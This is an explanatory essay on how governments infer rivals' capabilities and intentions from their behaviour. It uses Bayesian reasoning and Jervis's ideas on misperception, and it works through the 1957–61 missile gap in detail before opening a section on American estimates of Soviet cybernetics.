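# How governments read rivals' reactions in technology competition, and when the readings are self-serving

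## How a rival's behaviour is used as evidence, and when the reading is self-serving

Governments that compete over technology can rarely see inside each other's laboratories or cabinet rooms, so they draw conclusions from what a rival does in the open, including its boasts, protests, silences, and what it buys or refuses to buy. American and Soviet officials read each other this way over missiles and computers during the Cold War, and American and Chinese officials do it now over advanced chips and artificial intelligence (AI). Such readings are often wrong, and sometimes the error suits the government that makes it. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) complained that students of international relations had generally ignored misperception.

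Suppose a government uses export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of certain technology abroad or require a licence for it, to stop sales of a machine to a rival. The rival protests loudly, and officials say this proves the ban is working, because the rival wouldn't complain if the ban did no harm. They may be right, but they wrote the ban and their standing depends on its success. If the rival had said nothing, they might have treated that as evidence too, by saying it was hiding the damage.

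These officials want to know about the rival's capability, meaning whether it can build the machine, buy it elsewhere or manage without it. But their evidence is a statement, which depends on the rival's intentions, including what it wants foreigners to believe. Jervis described a state's intentions as how it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and added that a government may not know these itself.

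Observers disagree about which evidence reveals a rival's intentions. In the 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Keren Yarhi-Milo tested three accounts of how they judge those intentions. In the first, they look at the adversary's armaments. In the second, they look at acts that require a sacrifice, such as pulling out of a foreign war or signing a binding treaty, and ignore statements that require none. In the third, Yarhi-Milo's own, they attend to evidence selectively. Leaders trust vivid impressions and their private theories of how states behave, while intelligence agencies trust the things they are good at counting. The selective account best fitted more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

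Jervis's 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, divides the evidence into two kinds. A signal is behaviour that a state intends as a message and can easily fake. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to the underlying fact because, as the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains, faking it would require too great a sacrifice or it is too integral to the actor. Jervis's 1968 article gives an example of an index. Several ships bound for Cuba before the missile crisis had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, so their cargo was bulky but light, and hardly anything except strategic missiles fitted that description. He thought only an analyst trying to show that Moscow would take great risks would have noticed this.

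An index is only as reliable as the theory used to interpret it. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that shaky governments start wars to distract their people will treat social unrest in an adversary's cities as an index of aggression, while a colleague who does not believe this will see no connection. Indices also become unreliable once the rival learns that someone is reading them. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) cites a historian's remark that the fiercest Russophobe in Disraeli's cabinet would have calmed down on reading the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But a tsar who knew that the British could read these telegrams could have used them to deceive.

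In the ban example, the protest is a signal. If the rival's firms paid triple the old price for smuggled machines, that would be much closer to an index.

### How much a protest can prove

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to say how strong a piece of evidence is. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

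The likelihood ratio is the probability of the behaviour if the ban hurts, divided by its probability if the ban does not hurt.

Suppose an official is undecided about whether a ban is hurting a rival, and so starts with a probability of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1. A rival hurt by the ban will very probably protest, say with a probability of 0.9. A rival that is not hurt also has reasons to protest. It may dislike the precedent, want a concession on some other matter, or hope to persuade the other side that the ban is already harsh enough, so suppose it protests with a probability of 0.8. If the rival protests, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the new odds are 1.125 to 1. The official has learned almost nothing from the protest, because the probability has risen only from 0.50 to 1.125 / 2.125, or about 0.53.

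A colleague assumes that an unhurt rival would protest with a probability of only 0.2. That makes the ratio 4.5 and the new probability 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how often this rival complains about restrictions that do it no harm. The rival's past conduct can help answer that question. Anyone who claims that "the protest proves it" considers only the 0.9 probability that a hurt rival would protest and ignores the probability that an unhurt one would too.

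Repeated protests add less evidence when they share a cause. Ten protests with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each would raise the probability from 0.50 to about 0.76 if they were independent. If one ministry sent one instruction to ten embassies, the ten protests together are only about as much evidence as one. Jervis warned in 1968 that events often give "less independent support" to a policymaker's view than he realises, because that view has already shaped how he interprets each event.

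Now take silence. Each official's assumptions about protest also fix what silence would mean.

| Assumed probability that an unhurt rival protests | Overall chance of a protest | Belief that the ban hurts, after a protest | Belief that the ban hurts, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

In each row, the average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by the chances of reaching them, equals the starting figure. For the first official, 0.85 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.33 comes to 0.50, and for the colleague, 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 also comes to 0.50. This always holds, because the probability that the ban hurts is the probability that it hurts and the rival protests, plus the probability that it hurts and the rival stays silent, and the weighted average is that same sum. So if a protest raises the belief, silence has to lower it. An official who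 would have become more confident either way should have been more confident before anything happened. In the first row, the protest that everybody expected raises the official's belief by three points, while silence, which would have been a surprise, would have lowered it by seventeen.

An official can coherently treat both a furious protest and silence as evidence that a ban is hurting a rival, as long as some response in between counts as evidence against it. Suppose a hurt rival protests furiously with probability 0.5, makes a routine complaint with probability 0.2 and says nothing with probability 0.3, while for an unhurt rival the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Fury and silence then both suggest that the ban is hurting the rival (likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 3), and a routine complaint suggests that it isn't (about 0.29). An official who reasons this way has to be willing to say,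 when a routine complaint arrives, that the ban probably isn't working.

### Wanting, expecting and pretending

One reason an official might settle on 0.2 when 0.8 is nearer the truth is motivated inference, which means drawing conclusions from evidence in a way shaped by what one wants or needs to be true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), describes how this works. People who only want the right answer use the methods they think best, while people who want a particular answer search memory for facts and rules that favour it, and build from them a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that their search was one-sided, or that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different answer. If they cannot build a respectable case, they give up the answer they wanted, often for one they dislike. Within that limit,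 their wishes still affect their judgement. In one of Kunda's experiments, women were harder to convince that caffeine endangered women if they consumed a lot of it than if they consumed little, and men showed no such difference.

Jervis and Richard Ned Lebow applied the idea to deterrence, as did Janice Gross Stein. French (2014), in *Motivated Reasoning in US-China Deterrence and Reassurance*, sums up the argument that leaders who regard a course of action as absolutely necessary interpret incoming information in ways that confirm it will succeed. Jervis described statesmen who see no diplomatic way out and expect their military position to worsen. He argued that they convince themselves they could win a war now because otherwise they would have to admit that their dilemma has no solution. Officials who have staked a policy on a ban face a milder version of this problem.

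The main alternative to a self-serving explanation is unmotivated error, a mistake that comes from poor data, prior beliefs or the ordinary limits of thinking rather than from any interest. Jervis in 1968 thought that much so-called wishful thinking was really unmotivated error. When American officials misjudged the political climate in Cuba at the time of the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, their theory that communist governments are unpopular would have produced the mistake even without wishful thinking. He made a stronger argument from cases in which officials hoped for one thing and expected another. Washington would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it expected otherwise and read ambiguous evidence as confirming that expectation.

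He also doubted that fitting facts to a theory is always a mistake. Evidence about intentions nearly always permits several readings, just as a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can cast the same image on the retina. People need a theory to interpret such evidence, and they shouldn't abandon a good one at the first fact that doesn't fit. Still, he thought policymakers more often hold on to a view too long than give it up too easily.

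The line between wanting and expecting is hard to draw, and scholars draw it in different places. French counts the desire to keep one's beliefs consistent as a motive, and so treats China's response to American assurances in the autumn of 1950 as motivated reasoning. As American-led forces advanced through North Korea, President Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, publicly promised to respect China's border. Mao and his colleagues, who regarded the United States as an imperialist power bent on expansion, dismissed the promises. They pointed to American planes that had strafed Chinese territory and to General MacArthur's talk of dominating Asian ports from the air. The case is well documented as an example of people protecting a belief, but it is a weak example of motivated inference in the narrower sense, because French does not show that Mao wanted the Americans to be hostile.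 His strong expectation of hostility, together with the American bombs that fell on the Chinese side of the river, explains most of the response.

Officials may also exaggerate without misreading the evidence. For example, a minister may privately think the ban has a 50% chance of working but tell parliament it is certain to work. Jervis noted in 1968 that the demands of leadership push politicians to express fewer doubts than they have. Historians can sometimes detect this by comparing private papers with public speeches, though officials who repeat a claim for long enough may come to believe it.

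### Planning for the worst

An official can also talk as if a danger were likely because he has a duty to prepare for it. A worst-case estimate describes the most a rival could do, not what it will probably do, and acting on one can be sensible. If an unmet threat would do 20 times as much damage as the burden of preparing for it, preparation is worthwhile whenever the probability of the threat exceeds 1 in 20. A planner who sees only a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real should therefore still prepare. The mistake is to quote the worst-case estimate later as a forecast.

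Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence, set out the case for worst-case planning when he described the views of his employer, Senator Henry Jackson. Jackson held that the country should build up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because it would need the weapons if the Russians were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. Jervis quoted this as an example of how statesmen overlook the possibility that a peaceful rival will see the build-up as a threat and arm in reply, which makes a false alarm more harmful than the wasted money alone. If that reaction adds a loss of 9 units to the sums above, but only when the rival is harmless, preparation is worthwhile only when the probability of the threat exceeds about 0.34. Whether worst-case planning is prudent therefore depends partly on how the rival will interpret it.

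Two schools of thought disagree about how to read a rival's behaviour. On the deterrence view, which takes the 1930s as its model, the great danger is an aggressor who underestimates how firmly others will resist. Defenders make this worse when they misjudge the aggressor's hostility and offer compromises that he takes for weakness. On the spiral view, which takes 1914 as its model, two states with differences they could resolve each exaggerate the other's hostility. Each arms for safety and frightens the other into arming, which political scientists call the security dilemma. If a rival protests against a ban, a deterrence theorist will tend to see an ambitious state that has been checked, while a spiral theorist will tend to see a frightened one.

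Jervis argued that the two camps share more theory than they think. In the Cold War they disagreed about Soviet intentions, so neither model could settle the dispute. Growing hostility also doesn't show that a spiral is at work. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s because the two governments wanted incompatible things in China, and understanding each other better would not have changed that.

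On balance, though, Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know their own motives and assume that everyone else can see them; Acheson was sure that China would not feel threatened by American troops near its border. They also see threats in gestures that an outsider would call partly friendly, as Jervis thought the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles did with Khrushchev's arms cuts in the 1950s. Threats also get more news coverage than restraint does. There are important exceptions, such as the many British officials in the 1930s who attributed German hostility to a fear of encirclement.

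### Four tests for a self-serving reading

An outsider cannot observe a motive directly, so evidence for one must come from comparisons. Kunda named the two that work in a laboratory. Researchers can give the same message to people with opposite goals, or give opposing messages to people with the same goal. Historians cannot assign goals and messages, but the records sometimes contain similar comparisons, and four questions help to find them.

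If the agency that runs a ban finds that it hurts the rival, and the firms that lose sales find that it does not, their interests are an obvious possible explanation. Jervis made a similar argument about the CIA. Its former director, Allen Dulles, had claimed that the agency could judge fairly because it made no policy and was not committed to any weapon. Jervis replied that it still had a stake in a picture of the Cold War that made espionage and subversion important. But agencies can also differ because they hold different files and hire different experts. Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence organisations judge intentions largely from weapons because they have spent years learning to count them, which can happen without anyone wanting a particular answer. A match between interest and reading is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish that the reading is self-serving.

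A second comparison is with how officials would have read the opposite behaviour. If they would have drawn the same conclusion from it, theirs is a reversible reading. In French's account of 1950, the American navy secretary spoke of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace" and the Truman administration disowned the remark. China's state press treated the remark as the real policy and the disavowal as an attempt to hide it. The best evidence of a reversible reading is a prediction written down beforehand, which is why Jervis urged policymakers to say in advance what would count against their views. Without one, historians have to guess what officials would have said, and their own wishes may bias the guess. A reversible reading may also be correct, since some rivals do lie, or it may reflect only a firm belief. Someone who is 99% sure of a belief, and meets evidence half as likely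 if the belief is true as if it is false, ends up 98% sure, which looks from outside like no change.

Another possible sign of a self-serving reading is that unwelcome evidence has to meet a higher standard. An agency might accept a single defector's word that the ban has crippled a factory, but want three sources and a photograph if he reports that it has not. This is the kind of bias that psychologists have documented best, but it also has the best defence. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the argument that a person with well-founded beliefs is right to expect more flaws in evidence that contradicts them. The defence fails if the beliefs were badly founded. The paper also describes a deeper difficulty, which researchers call observational equivalence. People tend to want what they already believe, so a wish and a prior belief predict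 the same double standard. The most informative cases are therefore those in which an official expected a conclusion he feared. If he then demanded extra proof of it, his prior belief cannot be the reason.

The remaining test is whether the reading changes when the interest changes. Suppose a ministry called a ban crippling while defending it, but calls it useless after a new minister decides to resume sales. The ministry has kept its files and most of its staff, so differences in data and expertise can't easily explain the change. That makes this result the hardest of the four to explain away. Even so, new evidence may have arrived in the same months, or the minister may have decided to resume sales because the ministry had already concluded that the ban was useless. An unchanged reading doesn't rule out self-interest either, since people who have defended an estimate in public may stick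 to it long after their original reason for wanting it has gone.

A reading can be true even when the person making it has not weighed the evidence with an open mind. Jervis pointed out that Churchill, like Chamberlain, fitted every ambiguous report about the Nazis into what he already thought. Churchill was right, and so was Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. The military departments generally disagreed. Vansittart's explanation was that he "knew the Germans better", but Jervis could not find that he had reasoned more carefully than the departments or had more evidence.

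## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials, politicians and journalists believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. They called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap. In February 1960, the American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had four. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States had at least as many ICBMs in place as the Soviet Union throughout the period.

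According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Soviet police kept foreigners out of most of the country, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no agent with access to the missile programme. Radar could follow test flights, and from 1956 the U-2 spy plane photographed parts of Soviet territory. The Americans therefore knew a good deal about the missile itself but almost nothing about how many the Soviets were making or where they meant to put them, so they inferred both from Soviet behaviour.

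### From bombers to missiles

A similar scare over bombers came before the missile gap. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés reported seeing 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft seem to have flown round the reviewing stand in different formations. By 1956 the intelligence agencies were predicting that the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

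Economists at the CIA undermined that prediction by studying the tail numbers of Bison bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint. The economists saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was probably making bombers in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, partly because of the factory's floor space and partly because it believed Moscow wanted to be able to hit a wide range of American targets soon. The Air Force replied that the CIA's sample was too small.

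On 26 August 1957, the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful flight of an ICBM. On 4 October the Soviets used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These flights were indices in Jervis's sense, since a country can't put a satellite into orbit without a powerful enough rocket. But they were indices of what Soviet engineers could build, not of whether Soviet commanders would want hundreds of these rockets.

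That December the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst who had worked on the estimates, called this the greatest overestimate of the period in a 1968 review included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Kaplan thinks the estimators kept the figure of 500 and replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs". Stoertz recalled that they presumed Moscow had cut its bombers in favour of missiles. On either account, the failure of the bomber forecast did not weaken the estimators' underlying belief that the Soviet Union wanted to threaten the United States with a large nuclear force as soon as it could.

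### A pause in the tests

On 16 January 1958 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, showed the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, a chart of Soviet missile tests. The Soviets had not tested an ICBM since the first flights ended in early September. Dulles wondered whether they felt they had "over-alerted" the United States, or had found a way to test that American equipment did not detect.

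President Eisenhower said that, "shooting from the hip", he would guess the Soviets were having trouble with their missiles, because in his experience armies test a weapon more often as it matures. General Nathan Twining reported that General Lauris Norstad thought so too. Harold Stassen asked whether the season mattered, and Dulles thought it made little difference. Admiral Lewis Strauss suggested that the Soviets might be content with the tests they had done, which he said was why they had held no atomic tests in August 1951 and August 1953. Eisenhower found it incredible that a military organisation would be content with an existing weapon.

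These explanations implied very different Soviet forces. A country having trouble with its missile would deploy it late, while a country satisfied with its missile might already be tooling up the factory. To choose between them, the Council needed to know how often troubled and successful programmes pause, but it had almost no precedents because no country had yet deployed an ICBM. Eisenhower's guess was closer than Strauss's, though not exactly right. The CIA later concluded that Moscow had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles, which worked but were too cumbersome to field in large numbers.

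Some officials were relaxed about exaggerating Soviet capabilities, a form of worst-case planning. In May 1958 the president's science adviser, James Killian, told the National Security Council that the Soviets were about a year ahead in both intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles. Defence Secretary Neil McElroy wondered whether this overstated their abilities. According to the Council's *Memorandum of discussion at the 365th NSC meeting of the NSC* (1958), he added, "It might be well if we did so over-estimate their capabilities", though he said the Council should bear the matter in mind.

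Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the air force, didn't believe in the pause. His informant was Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the company that made the American Atlas ICBM. In the summer of 1958 Dulles told Symington that the Soviets had launched six ICBMs. *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, written that August, gives figures from two unnamed sources for Soviet firings over ranges of 3,500 miles or more. One source's figures add up to about 55 firings and the other's to about 80. Symington also argued that the CIA must have missed most of the tests, because six were too few to lead to the 500 operational missiles it expected the Soviets to have within two or three years of their first ten. The Americans, by comparison, planned about 100 test firings of the Atlas by the time some 64 were ready.

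Symington and Lanphier were right that six tests didn't fit a forecast of 500 missiles, but either number could have been wrong. They concluded that there had been more tests. Dulles had an interagency committee look for them. It found none, and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles as ICBMs. Over the following months, CIA analysts came to believe that the forecast was too high. Symington and Lanphier's conclusion suited them both, because Symington was preparing to run for president on the weakness of American defences and Lanphier's employer wanted a large missile contract.

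### A boast and a count

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, asked the agency's specialists in Soviet broadcasts to analyse Moscow's claims about its rockets. In June he and a colleague, Edward Proctor, wrote a paper assessing the specialists' work, in which they accepted as fact that mass production had begun. In August 1960, according to the *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the agencies still thought that series production had probably begun in early 1959, although they had no direct evidence of its rate.

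Khrushchev's announcement was a signal that was easy to fake. A Soviet leader with a growing arsenal would have reason to boast about it, and so would one who had almost nothing and feared that the Americans would find out. When Khrushchev's son asked him why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. Timothy Naftali drew a connection to Khrushchev's budget at *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a public discussion among historians and former officials held by the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library. He said that late in 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend more on consumers and less on conventional forces, and to rely on missiles that would not be ready for years, so he needed the Americans to think he already had them. If strong and weak leaders are about equally likely to make a boast, its likelihood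 ratio is close to 1, and the CIA should have learned almost nothing from it.

Khrushchev may also have known how well the bluff was working. John Prados, another historian at the discussion, pointed out that William Whalen, an American army officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had access to the secret American estimates.

In August 1959 the CIA turned to better evidence when Dulles reconvened the Hyland panel, a group of missile engineers and officers led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. When the panel last met, in November 1958, the Soviets had carried out ten ICBM tests, and it expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. The Soviets carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. Until then the agencies had believed it was a crash programme, one that takes priority over almost everything else.

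This was a good inference. The panel had committed itself to a number before the tests, so it couldn't adjust its expectations to fit the result. The inference also went against the financial interests of several members, who built missiles and would have gained business from a Soviet crash programme.

The number of tests was better evidence of how fast the Soviets were developing the missile than of how many they would deploy. The panel did not doubt that they would deploy it, because they were still testing it and showed no sign of developing a successor. It thought they might have as many as 400 to 500 in operation by late 1962. The missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed a lot of support equipment, and used a fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. It made an excellent space rocket and remained the main booster of the Soviet space programme.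 The panel's agenda had even included the possibility that many of the supposed ICBM tests were really work on space vehicles.

### What the agencies predicted

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal judgement agreed among the American intelligence agencies, in which any agency may record its dissent. In February 1960 the agencies approved the most important NIE of these years, the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (NIE 11-8-59). It forecast for the first time how many Soviet missiles would be on launchers, since a missile in a warehouse can't be fired at short notice.

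American analysts had no Soviet missile bases to count, so they reasoned from what Soviet planners would want. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give Moscow a very high assurance of severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the American nuclear bombers. Only a crash programme could produce that many in time, and they saw no sign of one. They concluded that Moscow probably wanted a smaller force, large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if it thought one was coming. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, disagreed. He thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it.

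The table sets the two forecasts beside the number of launchers that CIA analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force's estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, the date the scare centered on, was within the range that the other agencies accepted. Army and Navy intelligence chose the bottom of that range, about 140, which was still 35 times too high. All the members of the board agreed that more than 200 was unlikely, and none recorded a figure below 140.

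Walsh and his colleagues disagreed more than their launcher estimates show. The numbers were almost the same, but Walsh credited the Soviet missile with better accuracy and reliability. On his assumptions, about 185 launchers would give the Soviets a reasonably high assurance of crippling SAC's air bases in mid-1961, so he considered the force far more dangerous than his colleagues did.

Dulles defended the new estimate at a hostile Senate hearing in January 1960, where senators wanted to know why the threat had shrunk. The new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had just told Congress that the earlier figures described what the Soviets could do in theory, while the new ones described what they probably would do. This looked like a trick to Senator Symington, who, as Stoertz remembered it, charged that the administration had manipulated the intelligence so that it could balance the budget.

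Dulles then ordered the agencies to re-examine the evidence and settle their differences, but their estimates ended up further apart. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the rival figures from August 1960, and the next table adds the estimates before and after. Each figure is a forecast of how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1961, when they actually had four.

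| Date of estimate | Main or CIA figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |

For mid-1963 the August estimate was just as divided. The CIA expected 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

### What missing evidence could prove

By the spring of 1960 the agencies had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might be putting ICBMs. They had confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. They rated no other site as probable and only four as possible.

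Stoertz recorded the estimators' rule that the absence of firm evidence of deployment could not be interpreted to mean the absence of deployment. Whether that is a good rule depends on the size of the force. Suppose the Americans have photographed a tenth of the places where a base could be, and would recognise any base they photographed. If the Soviets have one base, the chance of missing it is 0.9, so finding nothing is hardly evidence against it. If they have 20 bases scattered at random, the chance of missing them all is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 0.12. An analyst choosing between 20 bases and none should then cut the odds on 20 to about an eighth of what they were. If the Americans have photographed half the possible places, the chance of missing all 20 falls below one in a million.

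Governments choose where to build their bases, and one that knows about the spy planes can build where they seldom fly. But a large programme leaves other traces. Inlow and Proctor asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and used the answers to work out what a Soviet programme of 500 missiles would need. Inlow put it at hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, along with numerous factories. The limits of U-2 coverage could explain why nobody had photographed the bases, but not why nobody had noticed the effort needed to build them.

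Inlow's argument relied on an analogy with American methods, and it was better for ruling out 500 missiles than for choosing between four and 50. Even so, the CIA should have cut its forecast much further in response. It still expected 400 launchers by mid-1963. One reason, described in Stoertz's review, is that the estimators had meant to adjust their figures gradually. Kaplan gave another at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library. Almost everyone in the intelligence agencies thought the Soviets aimed to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, and accepting that they had only a few dozen missiles would have meant giving up that theory, because so few missiles were not enough for such an attack.

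### Satellites and a spy

The U-2 might have settled the question sooner, but on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot one down on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected ICBM site in northern Russia, and Eisenhower's overflights ended. In August the first successful mission of Corona, the American spy satellite programme, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In December another satellite photographed Plesetsk.

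Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began meeting British and American officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Like Khrushchev's boasts, this was only a statement, but Penkovsky took a risk in making it that Khrushchev had not, and the Soviets arrested him in late 1962. When Inlow read the first report, he reflected that after three years of urgent searching the evidence for a large deployment "really hadn't been much".

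Analysts needed more than Penkovsky's word. During 1961 they also learned that the Soviets were testing a smaller missile, the SS-7, whose fuel could be stored in its tanks, which gave Moscow an obvious reason to have held back on the SS-6. Satellite pictures of the first bases showed launch sites that looked much like those at the test range. Analysts now knew what to look for, so a photograph with no launcher in it finally counted as evidence that there was none. In September the Hyland panel put the number of working launch pads at no more than 25, and a new NIE estimated 10 to 25 launchers, though both figures were still too high.

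The Air Force dissented again, arguing that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 in the meantime and then build the newer missiles faster than the other agencies expected. In June it had predicted 1,450 launchers by mid-1966. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force officers could argue that there were missiles in any area nobody had photographed. Some at SAC went further and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that more photography could not disprove.

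### How much the services' interests explain

Each service's estimate of the Soviet missile force closely matched its budget interests. A large Soviet force would justify more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force operated. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and did better if the Soviet force was small. Bird and Bird reprint a history of the affair by two CIA officers, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, who counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and concluded that the footnotes served each service's short-term interests.

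Stoertz rejected the charge in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting). He had known some of these officers and thought most of them believed their own analysis. An officer who had spent his career in SAC was convinced that any great power would want a large intercontinental force, and he had good reason to think that Khrushchev saw the United States as an enemy. But sincere officers could still have made motivated inferences, which Kunda found people do not notice in themselves.

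The services had agreed at first, which is a better point in their defence. Stoertz remembered them all accepting the early estimates of 500 missiles, although they were already competing for money. If interest alone had set the numbers, the Army's estimate would have been low from the start. Kunda's limit on motivated inference may explain the early agreement. A respectable case for a small Soviet force was hard to make just after Sputnik and much easier to make in 1960, after two years of slow testing and photographs that showed no missiles.

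The Navy's estimate of Soviet missiles was closer to the true number than the CIA's or the Air Force's, but it was low partly because the Navy had long thought little of Soviet engineers. Kaplan reports that Keith Brewer, the head of the Navy's intelligence office, had worked on the atomic bomb at Oak Ridge during the war and could not believe that another country was smart enough to build one. For years he refused to accept that the Soviets had exploded a bomb. His office's estimate of Soviet nuclear weapons material was about a fifth of what other agencies estimated.

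The clearest sign of a self-serving reading is how the Air Force treated the tests. It had joined in taking the burst of firings in 1957 as evidence of a large programme. When the firings slowed, Stoertz recalled, it decided that the Soviets were getting ready to deploy. This looks like a reversible reading, since there is no sign that the Air Force named any rate of testing that would have counted against a large force, although the Hyland panel in effect had. The Army and Navy took a bigger risk by reading the lack of evidence as a lack of missiles, because a single photograph of a big missile field would have refuted them.

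The Air Force was also stricter with other people's evidence than with its own. In the bomber dispute, it had told the CIA that a set of tail numbers was too small a sample. In early 1960, it briefed the other agencies on its long list of suspected missile sites, but the committee in charge of missile intelligence had to ask for the data behind the list. Officers who were already sure that the missiles existed might have applied the same double standard, however.

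John F. Kennedy is the best candidate for a case in which the interest itself changed. As a senator and then as the Democratic candidate for president, he used the gap to attack Eisenhower's government. Day has shown that Kennedy knew about the secret intelligence, since Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960. In October he still told a television audience that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Once he was president, a gap would have been his own problem. His administration began to back away from the claim soon after he took office, months before the agencies corrected their estimates.

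The timing looks bad for Kennedy, but the first satellite pictures had also arrived by then. In 1960 he could have found support for his claim in the Air Force's figures, or even the CIA's. He had also defended his position as prudent, saying that in an age of uncertainty he wanted the country "to err on the side of security". Prudence could justify building missiles, which the United States went on to do in large numbers, but not claiming that the Soviets would be ahead. Later, in a conversation he secretly taped, Kennedy joked that he was one of those who had spread the myth, "a patriotic and misguided man".

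Eisenhower had an interest in seeing a small threat, because it justified his smaller defence budget. But his doubts about the missile gap came partly from checking an earlier claim. When talk of the gap began, he had an aide find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learned how many assumptions had gone into it.

Stoertz's review is the fullest defence of the estimators, though he was one of them. He concedes that they "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, and blames mainly thin evidence. The estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, but the missile was too important and the Pentagon needed figures for its plans. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, made the same case in a February 1961 briefing note, writing that they could have waited for better evidence if the weapon had mattered less.

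That explains why the agencies gave figures they didn't trust, but not why the figures were so high or the range so narrow. With so little evidence in February 1960, they should have given a wider range, probably from a handful of launchers to a couple of hundred. They gave 140 to 200. Rivalry between the services can't account for much of the error either. The Air Force and Army estimates for mid-1961 differed by only about 45 launchers, and even the Army's was 136 too high, though the Army had every reason to want a low number. Most of the error came from the agencies' shared beliefs about Soviet aims, which Stoertz thought were not wrong in the long run. The Soviets did eventually build a very large missile force, and American estimates of it were sometimes too low.

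## American estimates of Soviet cybernetics and computers

In October 1962, about a year after satellite photographs had disproved the missile gap, members of the Kennedy administration heard that the Soviet Union was about to pull ahead in cybernetics. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had launched this field in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. It studies systems such as the thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off in response. Soviet enthusiasts hoped to run a whole economy on the same principle, with a national computer network collecting figures from factories so that planners could keep correcting the plan.

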